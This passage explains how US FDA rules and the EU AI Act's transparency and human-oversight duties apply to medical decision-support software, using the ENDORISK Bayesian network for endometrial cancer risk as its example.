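The 2022 guidance also excluded software that gives a risk score for a specific disease, which would have ruled out ENDORISK however well its developers explained it. In January 2026 the FDA eased its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation, but the four conditions in the Act remain the same. A company may need the FDA's permission to sell software that fails them, and to get it the company must show evidence that the software is safe and effective.

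### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to systems that draw inferences from data or from knowledge that people have encoded. It probably covers a Bayesian network whether an algorithm learned it or experts drew it. The strictest duties are for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs that approval under European device law.

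Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is a person or organization, such as a hospital, that uses the system in its work. The Act doesn't say that this requires a readable model, but it does require instructions that give the system's purpose, its accuracy, when it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. Article 14 adds that people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and overrule it.

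As passed, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest. A separate article gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it covers only listed uses, such as emergency triage, not medical devices in general.

A Bayesian network's form helps with part of this. A hospital can trace a risk back to named findings and probabilities, and the developers can use the graph to explain what the system takes into account. But the studies in earlier sections suggest that many clinicians would still need a shorter explanation to interpret the result. The graph also can't supply the information about accuracy and harm, which comes from testing. A gynaecologist could read every arrow in ENDORISK without learning that it underestimated the risk in advanced cancers in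 Brno. If ENDORISK went on sale as a high-risk system, its instructions would have to include this.
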